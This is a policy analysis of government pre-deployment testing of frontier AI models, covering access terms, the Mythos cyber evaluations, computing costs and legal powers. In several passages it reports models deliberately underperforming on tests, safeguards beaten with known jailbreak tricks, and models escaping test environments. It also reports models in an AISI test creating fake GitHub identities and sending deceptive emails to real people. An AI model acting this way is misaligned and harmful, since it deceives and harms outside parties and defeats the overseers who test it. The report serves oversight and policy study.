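Even without safeguards, a model may do worse on a test than it could. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide some of it from customers. If the team could read all the reasoning and found a remark that this looked like a test and that failing would be wise, it would know not to trust the failure. The deepest access is to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. With the weights, the team could run and modify the model without the developer. It could retrain the model slightly to bring out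 a hidden ability, and ask questions where the developer can't record them.

Finally, the developer may already know that its model is unusually good at attacking one kind of industrial software. A testing team without that information could spend all its time on office networks. The team would also benefit from knowing whether the training data included the test questions, because if it did, a high score might reflect memory more than skill.

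### From promises to signed agreements

Voluntary access began with political promises. In July 2023 leading developers promised the Biden White House they would let outsiders test their models before release. That November, at the British AI summit at Bletchley Park, several of them agreed to work with governments on such tests. Neither promise specified which version of a model the testers would get, or how long they would have it.

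In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving NIST access to their major new models before and after release, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* (May 2026), which uses CAISSI's earlier name. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements didn't cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests.

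The British and American institutes published their first joint pre-deployment test in November 2024. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, cyber security and software development, and attacked its safeguards with publicly known tricks. In most cases the model then gave answers that its safeguards should have blocked. A joint test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December. The institutes warned that their time and resources were limited.

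In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers with agreements to at least five. NIST had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the expansion a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

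CAISI's access seems fairly deep. NIST reports that developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings and let evaluators from other agencies take part. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. That total probably includes tests of models already on the market, so it doesn't show how many times CAISI had early access.

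NIST has not announced how many days its testers get, whether they can read a model's reasoning or whether they ever receive its weights. These terms probably vary. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes access to frontier models as fragmented, with developers setting different terms for different outsiders as they go along.

### What AISI found in Mythos

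Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and held it back from general release because of its hacking abilities. *That Mythos moment*, an analysis by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says AISI had early access. An outside test was useful because a developer can benefit from its model looking powerful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. AISI had tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models.

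The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

The harder kind is a simulated attack on a whole network. One simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos could not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment.

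From these results, AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own. It couldn't say whether the model would beat good defences, because the test network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. Performance was still rising when AISI reached its limit on computing per attempt, so the score is probably lower than the model's best.

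About a month later, AISI had a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, some of the improvement may be luck. Still, a government that had tested only the April version would have had no evidence that any model could complete Cooling Tower.

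AISI can get deep access to a model after its release as well as before. For a test in July, it turned off key cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had first come out in June, and gave both models internet access. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and that Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub, tried to trick the people who maintain software there and sent deceptive emails. AISI is now building tighter network controls and live monitoring.

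AISI did not publish how long it had access to Mythos Preview or whether it could see the model's reasoning. If AISI did not report a danger, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the danger was absent or AISI had no chance to find it.

### Which governments could test Mythos?

The UK had the clearest access. In the US, CAISI was testing unreleased models that spring, but NIST didn't name them in its announcement. Pisonero Hernández reported that Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. The EU AI Office couldn't require access until its powers took effect in August.

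The US government then showed how easily it could change the list. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Mythos 5, the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict what may go to foreigners, to that model and another called Fable 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes Anthropic as saying that the directive suspended access for any foreign national, inside or outside the US, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic decided it had to switch off both models for all customers.

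Taken literally, the directive also covered nearly everyone at AISI, and it is unclear whether AISI had an exemption. AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July, so any interruption was fairly short. In September, however, the White House's request to developers cut AISI off from new models for 17 days. Both restrictions came from the US government, which AISI doesn't answer to and whose decisions it can't override by spending more money.

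### The American order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and this one tells them to design a voluntary review of new models. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text, sets out how it should work:

- Agencies build a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying and protects government networks, decides which models qualify.
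- A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
- If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government may choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the model's release to the partners, which may be well before its public release. If a developer planned to give its model to partners on 1 March and to everyone on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January, about two months before the public.

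An earlier draft of the executive order set a 90-day period, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* says industry representatives argued that the longer period would slow product releases.

The order gives CAISSI no role by name, although a month earlier NIST had described it as the industry's main contact in government for testing. The lead agencies must consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST, among other officials. The order also defines covered models by their cyber abilities alone, so it might not cover a model that is dangerous only in biology. CAISSI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

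In August the White House finalised its framework for testing AI models, but it was still keeping the details private on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders know about the details only from leaks. Mills reported that the framework covers only closed models (those whose weights the developer doesn't release) with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either term. Officials would keep the models in high-security environments and log who used them.

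Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. This reduces the risk of testing a version that later changes, but leaves less time to fix what the testers find. Mills added that "employees", which Nolan takes to mean the developer's own staff, would have limited access to the model during the review.

If she is right, the review could limit a risk that pre-release tests usually miss. Developers often use a new model internally for some time before release, and it can cause harm during that period. OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, and Nolan reports that an unreleased model was involved. A government test shortly before the public launch would have come too late to prevent the hack.

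### How voluntary is "voluntary"?

The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or government clearance for new models. The approach is voluntary, except that developers can't opt out of the NSA's classified testing (Breaking Defense, 2026). The NSA could presumably test any model it can buy or download, but the order doesn't let it demand an unreleased one.

Critics think the government's other powers make the review compulsory in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, relies mainly on what happened that June. The administration applied export controls to Anthropic's models ten days after the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. OpenAI launched the model generally on 9 July, after Axios reported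 that the administration had approved the launch. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute has also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

The argument is fairly convincing. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to delay its release, so the company's refusal clearly had consequences. But the government may have had good security reasons for acting against those particular models, as the think tank accepts. GPT-5.6 also came out in full after only 13 days. The export controls show that the government can stop a release, which is a different power from getting a model early and testing it properly.

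It is hard to know how many developers take part. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but wouldn't name the companies involved (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Semafor reported industry concern that firms outside the August briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about the terms. The White House could fix this with little downside by publishing the unclassified parts of the terms.

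Secrecy also leaves AISI uncertain about its access to models. Mills reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could count as trusted partners. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI might always have to wait for the American review to finish.

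### What the EU can demand

The EU AI Act has separate rules for requesting information and for testing models. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over the technical documents the Act makes it keep, and any further information needed to check compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. It can do so to judge compliance when the information it has received isn't enough, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU, for example after a warning from its panel of independent experts. The Commission can demand access through the model's interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, though "technical means" could include them.

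A developer that refuses either kind of request, or gives misleading information, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is up to €600 million. Neither AISI nor CAISI has a similar power to fine developers.

| | AISI | CAISSI's agreements | Executive order review | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
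| When access starts | Before release, if the developer agrees | Before release, under the agreement | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Probably once the model is on the EU market |
| How long it lasts | Not published | Not published | Up to 30 days | No fixed limit |
| How deep it goes | Sometimes without key safeguards | Often with reduced or no safeguards | Not published | Interface, source code, other technical means |
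| Supporting information | Not published | Some, details not published | Not published | Technical documents and answers to questions |
| Can the developer refuse? | Yes | Yes | Yes, on paper | No, it risks a fine |

The EU's main weakness is timing, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The AI Office can still ask for early access to these models, but a developer could probably refuse without being fined. Models available only to a few selected partners, as Mythos Preview was, are a harder case. They might count as being on the market if some of those partners are in the EU.

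It is unclear how much the office has used its powers. *EU AI Office Hiring 40 Enforcement Staff Signals Q4 Crackdown* (Nair, 2026) reported that the office sent formal information requests to more than 30 developers on 29 August. This is weak evidence, because the article appears to be machine-written, 29 August was a Saturday, and the staff number it gives for the office dates from 2025. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026) is more credible. It relayed that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. The Commission may have asked informally, without using Article 91.

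On 4 December Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other organisations' systems.

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market, so some lawyers argue that it doesn't cover such incidents, The Next Web reported. If a company was testing an unreleased model when the hack happened, it can argue that it had no duties under the Act at the time.

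The same exemption does not cover testing in "real-world conditions", but an agent accidentally escaping and breaking into a real company probably doesn't count as such testing, because the Act defines it as a trial of a system for its intended purpose. The Commission may have a stronger argument that a developer with powerful models already on the EU market must manage those models' risks throughout their lives, including when it tests them. That would cover an incident involving a released model, but coverage of an unreleased model would still be doubtful.

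If the companies' reading of the Act is accepted, the EU will have strong powers over released models but almost none over dangerous tests before release. Hiring more staff at the AI Office would not change that, though amending the Act could.

### Why developers limit access

The most serious worry is theft, because a developer can't disable a stolen copy of a model's weights. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm with many technology clients, points out that the American review puts an unreleased model in the government's hands, and the firm calls strong safeguards critical. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers.

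Companies also want to protect trade secrets. A rival could use a model's written reasoning to train its own model, and documents about training methods might be even more valuable. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), another law firm's analysis, tells developers to check what the government may do with shared information, how it guards against untrustworthy staff and how long its access lasts. The order promises protection on these points but, as Mondaq notes, leaves officials to settle the details later, including safeguards for weights.

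Delaying a release for testing can also hurt a developer. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI estimated in February 2026 that models' cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate they would grow by about 16% in 30 days and 55% in 90, so a model held back for three months could face much stronger competitors. A developer can shorten the delay by letting the government test the model while the developer finishes its own checks.

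AISI's July test gives developers another reason for caution, because a model without safeguards can do damage if the testers don't contain it. But this is a poor reason to keep testing inside companies, because Anthropic and OpenAI have had similar accidents in their own tests. One of Meta's models also broke into another company's systems during a test that a contractor ran.

Testers can often get the depth they need without taking a copy of the model.

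| Arrangement | What testers can do | Main risk to the developer | Main drawback for testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Use the model as a customer would | Very little | Safeguards can hide its abilities |
| Private interface, safeguards off | Measure its full abilities | Someone steals the login | The developer can record the questions |
| Testing on the developer's premises | Retrain the model and read its reasoning | Visitors learn trade secrets | The developer controls the computers |
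| Weights on government computers | Everything, in private | Theft of the whole model | They have to guard it and find computers to run it |

Testing on the developer's premises addresses much of the worry about theft of the model. Testers could work on computers that hold the model but have no internet connection, and leave with only the results. This approach works less well when the test questions are secret, because the company might see them.

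Testing models at a neutral site might suit both governments and developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the standards the NSA uses to judge models. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. They could presumably also host sensitive tests. This is one part of the access problem where extra money would help, if developers agreed to send their models there.

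### Who may see and use the results

Developers also limit what testers can do with the results. Some confidentiality is sensible, at least while a dangerous fault remains unfixed, but a company could also use it to hide a result that is merely embarrassing.

Under the draft Great American AI Act, a U.S. House of Representatives text, information that a company gives to CAISSI for its work would be exempt from freedom of information requests. CAISSI could publish the information only with the company's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the company activity it concerns.

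Suppose CAISSI tested an unreleased model under these terms and found that it gave useful help with a toxin. CAISSI could tell the company, and the draft lets its director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. But if the company refused consent, CAISSI probably couldn't warn the public, and a state regulator couldn't use the finding to require a fix. The regulator could presumably test the public version and act on its own results, but by then people would already be using the model.

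The argument for these terms is that companies will share more if they can't be punished for what they share. Similarly, in aviation, pilots who report their own mistakes get some protection from penalties. The argument is strongest for internal documents that CAISSI would otherwise never see, and weaker for test results, because the public has a good reason to know whether a product is dangerous.

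The draft is also unclear about which information it covers. A model that a company hands over is plainly "provided" to CAISSI, but a score that CAISSI calculates itself may not be. The draft would require CAISSI to refer problems found in private audits to the attorney general for enforcement, which seems to conflict with a ban on using company information to regulate. Congress could resolve both problems by protecting what companies submit and letting CAISSI publish its own findings after a fixed period for repairs.

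A rule that requires consent would also distort the public record. If CAISSI ran 20 tests and ten produced alarming results, companies might agree to publish nine of the reassuring results and five of the alarming ones. Readers would see 14 results, 36% of them alarming, when the true share was 50%.

The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to protect trade secrets and source code, but lets it use what it learns to enforce the law. Developers therefore have more reason to be careful about what they volunteer to the Commission's AI Office than about what they show CAISI or AISI, though they can't lawfully refuse a valid request from the Office.

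## Do public testers have enough computing power, and in the right places?

A body with permission to test a model also needs computers to run it on. Most leading models run on the developer's computers, and outsiders normally pay by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. AISI can easily afford this for the kinds of test it has described so far. Computers approved for secret material, or for holding a copy of a frontier model, are much scarcer, and a bigger budget would not quickly make more of them available.

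### What testers use it for

A model can use tens of millions of tokens trying to break into a network, compared with a few hundred to answer a chemistry question. The break-in uses so many because the model repeatedly types a command, reads the result and decides what to try next, rereading much of its earlier work at each step. Testers also repeat each task several times, which multiplies the total.

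Retraining a model to draw out hidden abilities takes a different kind of computing. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) gives an idea of how much. It describes training a fairly small model to reason with the help of retrieved documents. The final training run took about 80 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour). The whole project used 3,700, almost all of them for other experiments. Frontier models are much larger and would need more.

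AISI also uses computing power for safety research. According to *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an AISI job notice from 2026, its Model Transparency team studies whether models recognise tests or hide their reasoning. The team experiments on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and builds systems for large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It can't do most of this work through a developer's ordinary interface, so it needs its own or borrowed chips.

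### How much a small allowance hides

Testers usually cap the tokens a model may use on each attempt. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported the results of raising that cap for a set of private hacking tasks, which AISI did with the security company Irregular. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and gave the models a tool that condensed their earlier work so they could keep going. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only after the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

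Each doubling of the token allowance raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain of that size takes more tokens than the last. If going from 10 million to 20 million tokens adds five percentage points, the next five points take another 20 million.

The effect depends on the subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five public tests outside cyber security. The models made ten attempts at each task, and in five of those attempts they learned whether each answer was right.

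| Test | Usual allowance, tokens | Raised allowance, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

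The gains in mathematics and expert knowledge varied widely between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. Telling models whether their answers were right raised the gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.3 points to 15.5. Such feedback is more realistic in a hacking test, because a hacker can usually tell when an attack has worked.

A low token cap misleads most in tests of hacking. On 71 narrow cyber tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that the performance of all ten models tested was still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% success rate on tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million, they had the same success rate on tasks that would take about 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because AISI has said elsewhere that the longest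 task in this set takes 12 hours. Still, a minister who saw only the 2-hour figure would badly underestimate the models.

More computing power doesn't help once a test is too easy. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on AISI's longest narrow tasks, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. To learn more about such models, AISI needs harder tasks, which skilled people have to build.

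### What one evaluation costs

Suppose a body tests one model on 100 tasks, with 10 attempts at each task and 10 million tokens per attempt, at $10 per million tokens. All four numbers are illustrative.

100 × 10 × 10 million = 10 billion tokens

10 billion tokens × $10 per million = $100,000

AISI's published costs are mostly much lower. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a test of 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each and a cap of 2.5 million tokens. It also reports that a 100-million-token run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, or $0.85 per million tokens. At that price:

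70 × 5 × 2.5 million × $0.85 per million ≈ $740

With the higher cap of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and at most $60. The table applies these prices to AISI's full set of 96 narrow tasks and to The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network.

| Test of one model | Cost |
|---|---|
| Illustrative example | $100,000 |
| 70 narrow tasks, 5 attempts, 2.5 million tokens | Up to $740 |
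| 96 narrow tasks, 5 attempts, up to 50 million tokens | About $4,800 |
| The Last Ones, 10 attempts, 100 million tokens, at Opus prices | About $850 |
| The Last Ones, 10 attempts, 100 million tokens, at Mythos Preview's top list price | $125,000 |

The published price is probably so low because most tokens in a long attempt are text the model has already read, which developers tend to charge less for. Mythos Preview's list prices are $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, according to Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*. The last row is an upper limit because, as Crosley points out, charging every token at the higher rate overstates the bill.

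Even a $125,000 test would take only about 0.15% of the £60 million a year that DSIT had planned for AISI. It would take over 1% of CAISSI's budget, so CAISSI could not repeat it for every new model without giving up something else. But at Opus prices, the full set of narrow tasks and ten attempts at The Last Ones cost under $6,000 in total. The Institute for Progress estimates that one technical employee costs $350,000 a year, which would pay for about 60 of these cheaper evaluations.

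Developers might not charge government testers to use their models. For example, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, was supported by free credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Free use saves testers money, but the developer can also decide when to stop providing it.

### Caps, clocks and unsuitable machines

Developers commonly limit how many tokens a customer can use per minute, because many customers share the same chips. At a limit of 2 million tokens a minute, the illustrative evaluation of 10 billion tokens would take three and a half days. At 200,000 a minute, it would take almost five weeks, longer than many pre-release tests last. The limits that apply to AISI and CAISI are unclear. A body could ask for a higher limit in its access agreement, but a developer short of chips before a launch might refuse, however much the body offered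 to pay.

Long attempts also take time. With more computers, a tester could run ten attempts at once but could not finish any of them much sooner. McFadyen and colleagues estimated that a model working on TerminalBench uses about 7.3 million tokens in 3.3 hours. At that speed, one attempt of 100 million tokens would take 45 hours. If the software crashed late on the fifth day of a week's access, the tester would barely have time to run the attempt again.

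A tester can't run a closed model on a public supercomputer unless the developer hands over the weights, so these machines are better suited to open-weight models and training experiments. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) similarly treats supercomputers as the core resource for training and describes rented cloud computing as particularly useful for running finished models.

Some software also has to be changed before it will run on a particular machine. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful supercomputer, uses a different processor design from most servers. Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge, launched with Intel AI chips, while much AI software is written for Nvidia's. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, which runs Isambard-AI, doesn't offer general access for trying out code because of the funders' conditions, so a team may have to work out elsewhere how much computing time it needs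 before it can apply.

### AISI's place on Isambard-AI

AISI appears to have the best supply of computing power of the three bodies. Its engineers build systems on commercial clouds and host open-weight models themselves, according to an AISI job notice. It also has guaranteed time on the AI Research Resource, the group of public AI supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI. The UK government promised AISI's predecessor priority access in 2023, and in July 2025 DSIT promised AISI a dedicated track and let it decide how to use its share.

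DSIT didn't say how large that share would be. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, so running them all for a year would provide almost 48 million GPU-hours. The limits for other users indicate how large a share can be. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* gives these limits, except those for start-ups backed by the government's Sovereign AI fund, which are in the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

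| User | GPU-hours | Equivalent time on the whole machine |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, through the basic route | Up to 10,000 | About 2 hours |
| Small and medium-sized organisations | Up to 20,000 | About 4 hours |
| Projects in priority sciences | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 9 hours to 11 days |
| Sovereign AI companies | Up to 1 million | About 8 days |
| AISI | Not stated | Unknown |

If AISI had 1% of Isambard-AI, it would get about 477,000 GPU-hours a year, enough for nearly 6,000 training runs of 80 GPU-hours each. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* used Isambard-AI through access that AISI provided, which suggests that AISI has some computing time to spare. AISI may have wanted that work done anyway, so this is only modest evidence.

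Ordinary users have a harder time getting access. DSIT described Britain's public research computers as "routinely oversubscribed" and said some researchers had looked elsewhere or scaled back their plans. UKRI, the public research funder, gives successful applicants on the basic route three months to use their hours. AISI's dedicated track should let it skip that queue, but it still has to compete for a fixed number of chips. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a parliamentary answer, lists the same number of chips for Isambard-AI in April 2026 as at its launch the previous July. The Sovereign AI companies now also use that machine.

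The government plans to increase the resource's total capacity twentyfold by 2030. More money can't provide that capacity at once, because supercomputers take years to build. Isambard-AI went from funding to operation in under two years, compared with the usual three to five, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. In the meantime, AISI can rent chips from a cloud company, but it has to pay for them from its own budget, while time on a public machine is free.

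### American and European options

CAISI can run long tests of agents despite its small budget. In a joint test with AISI, it gave the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 up to 100 million tokens per attempt at a 32-step test called The Last Ones. NIST reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

For larger experiments, CAISSI could ask for computing time at the Energy Department's national laboratories, which run some of the world's largest supercomputers. The department is already a member of CAISSI's testing taskforce. The National AI Research Resource, a federal scheme that gives researchers computing time, is another possible source. It is unclear whether CAISSI has a regular allocation from either. Without one, it would have to compete with the laboratories' own scientists for time or pay for commercial cloud computing.

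The EU AI Office could in principle use the supercomputers of EuroHPC, a partnership through which European countries share machines, but it is unclear whether any time on them is reserved for the office. It would need that time mostly to study open-weight models. To test a closed model, it can use its legal power to demand access through the developer's interface, and the model then runs on the developer's computers.

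### Computers that can hold secrets

None of these arrangements is enough when the test questions are classified. A government can't type secret details of a weapon into a commercial chatbot, so it has to use the model on a computer approved for classified information. If that computer holds the developer's weights, it must also be secure enough to prevent their theft.

Such computers are rare, at least in the US. Mahmood relays a 2025 report that US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, had acquired 28 Nvidia H100 chips for classified work. Its chief data officer said that no one else he was tracking in the defence department had as much capacity on classified networks. His comparison covers only the military, and he may not have known about every machine. In the same year, large technology companies were building data centres with tens or hundreds of thousands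 of these chips.

A testing body could do useful work with 28 H100 chips. At the standard 80 gigabytes each, they have 2,240 gigabytes of memory in total. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes before it runs, so the chips could hold at most two copies. That is enough to ask a model secret questions, but hundreds of long attempts would be very slow. Over a year, the chips would provide about 245,000 GPU-hours, less than a fifth of the largest allocation open to a science project on Isambard-AI.

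Approved buildings, secure networks and permission to connect new equipment were probably harder to get than the chips, whose price doesn't explain the shortage. At roughly $30,000 each, 28 of them would cost under $1 million, a trivial sum for the US military. In March 2026, according to Mahmood, the Pentagon was still drafting technical standards for new secure data centres. He wants Congress to order shared government sites with at least 100,000 H100s or their equivalent, approved for top secret work, and thinks this might take as little as 18 months. CAISI would need only a small part of such a site, but the military and intelligence agencies would want time on it too.

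In Britain, DSIT wants AISI's computing to take place in "trusted environments", but it is unclear whether any part of Isambard-AI can hold classified data. AISI could borrow a secure machine from an intelligence or defence agency, if that agency had computing time to spare.

### Is computing just another line in the budget?

The Federation of American Scientists treats computing power largely as something money can buy. In its proposal for a national AI laboratory, it expects evaluations and experiments to need millions of dollars' worth of computing a year, which the laboratory could buy or rent. This view is reasonable for most current testing, since a body with money can open a cloud account in days and AISI's costs per attempt are low.

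That also describes CAISSI's position well. If it divided an extra $90 million in the Institute for Progress's proportions, about $6 million would go on computing. At the illustrative price of $100,000 each, that would pay for 60 evaluations a year, or about one every six days. CAISSI's staff would probably run out of time to design tests and check the results before they ran out of tokens.

Computing could become a more serious cost as models take on longer work. AISI estimates that a task which takes a person an hour costs an agent millions of tokens, and that a week's work takes billions. Suppose a body ran 100 week-long tasks with ten attempts at each and only a billion tokens per attempt:

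100 × 10 × 1 billion = 1 trillion tokens

Testing one model with a trillion tokens costs $850,000 at $0.85 per million tokens. At $10 per million, it costs $10 million, which is CAISSI's entire annual budget. Falling prices may offset some of this, but the newest models, which a government most wants to test, tend to be the most expensive.

AISI is trying to predict from short attempts how a model would do with more computing, so that it doesn't have to run every long attempt. It is also looking for the smallest computing allowance beyond which a model stops solving harder tasks. If either method works, a few good researchers could save a testing body more computing than it could easily buy. The savings would do little for secret tests, because even a short one needs an approved machine, and those are scarce.

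## Who decides what a testing body may examine, publish and act on?

CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's new model in June 2026, days before export controls led the company to switch it off. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the results had little influence on the government's decision. People the president listens to made that decision, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. With more money, CAISI could have tested the model more thoroughly, but the White House would still have had no obligation to read its report.

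Of the three main bodies, only the EU AI Office runs tests that can by law lead to an order against a developer, and even there politicians are in charge. AISI and CAISI can do only what their governments allow. This arrangement has worked much better for AISI, which still publishes its results and has ministers' attention.

### From a test to a decision

The US car safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards, as ABC News points out. To do the equivalent for AI models, a testing body needs four things that its budget doesn't provide.

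A testing body has its own legal basis if a law creates it and sets its duties. Without such a law, the government can rename, move or close it by an ordinary decision. Its independence depends on who chooses the tests and who can dismiss the director. Its freedom to publish determines whether anyone outside government learns of a bad result. To act on a result, it needs the authority to make a developer fix, restrict or withdraw a model.

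A testing body can be independent, free to publish or able to act on its findings without being all three. A university laboratory may be independent and free to publish but have no power over anyone, while a ministry can often ban a product even if it is not independent.

| | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None of its own | None of its own, though Congress funds it | EU AI Act, which gives the powers to the Commission |
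| Independence | Answers to ministers | Answers to the commerce secretary and, reportedly, the White House | Answers to commissioners, who may not take orders from national governments |
| Freedom to publish | Publishes often, but it is unclear who can stop a report | Very little published since June 2026 | No duty to publish evaluations |
| Power to act | None | None | The Commission can order fixes, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines |

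British ministers decide what AISI studies. When they renamed it in February 2025, they announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. An elected government is entitled to set priorities for its own staff, and AISI may do better work with fewer subjects. But ministers could drop a subject in the same way because it was inconvenient, and AISI would have no legal grounds to object.

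The US government can act against a dangerous model, as it showed in June by imposing controls on an Anthropic model, but its powers have no formal link to CAISSI's tests. LawAI argues that officials had to improvise with powers that weren't designed for frontier AI, may not have been lawful for this purpose and gave Anthropic no due process. The Washington Post reported that members of Congress from both parties asked officials what analysis they had done before imposing the controls.

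### CAISSI's year

CAISI's troubles in 2026 began in April, when Collin Burns lost the director's job within days of getting it. According to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk, the White House forced him out after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. The Commerce Department has not confirmed that motive. An official told Mitchell that the department had decided to "move in a different direction", and it chose Chris Fall instead.

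That same month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick apparently invited two White House officials to co-manage CAISSI: Michael Kratsios, the president's science director, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. This became public only in October, when Reuters relayed a report from the news site The Information citing an unnamed senior Commerce official. In May the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website about CAISSI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

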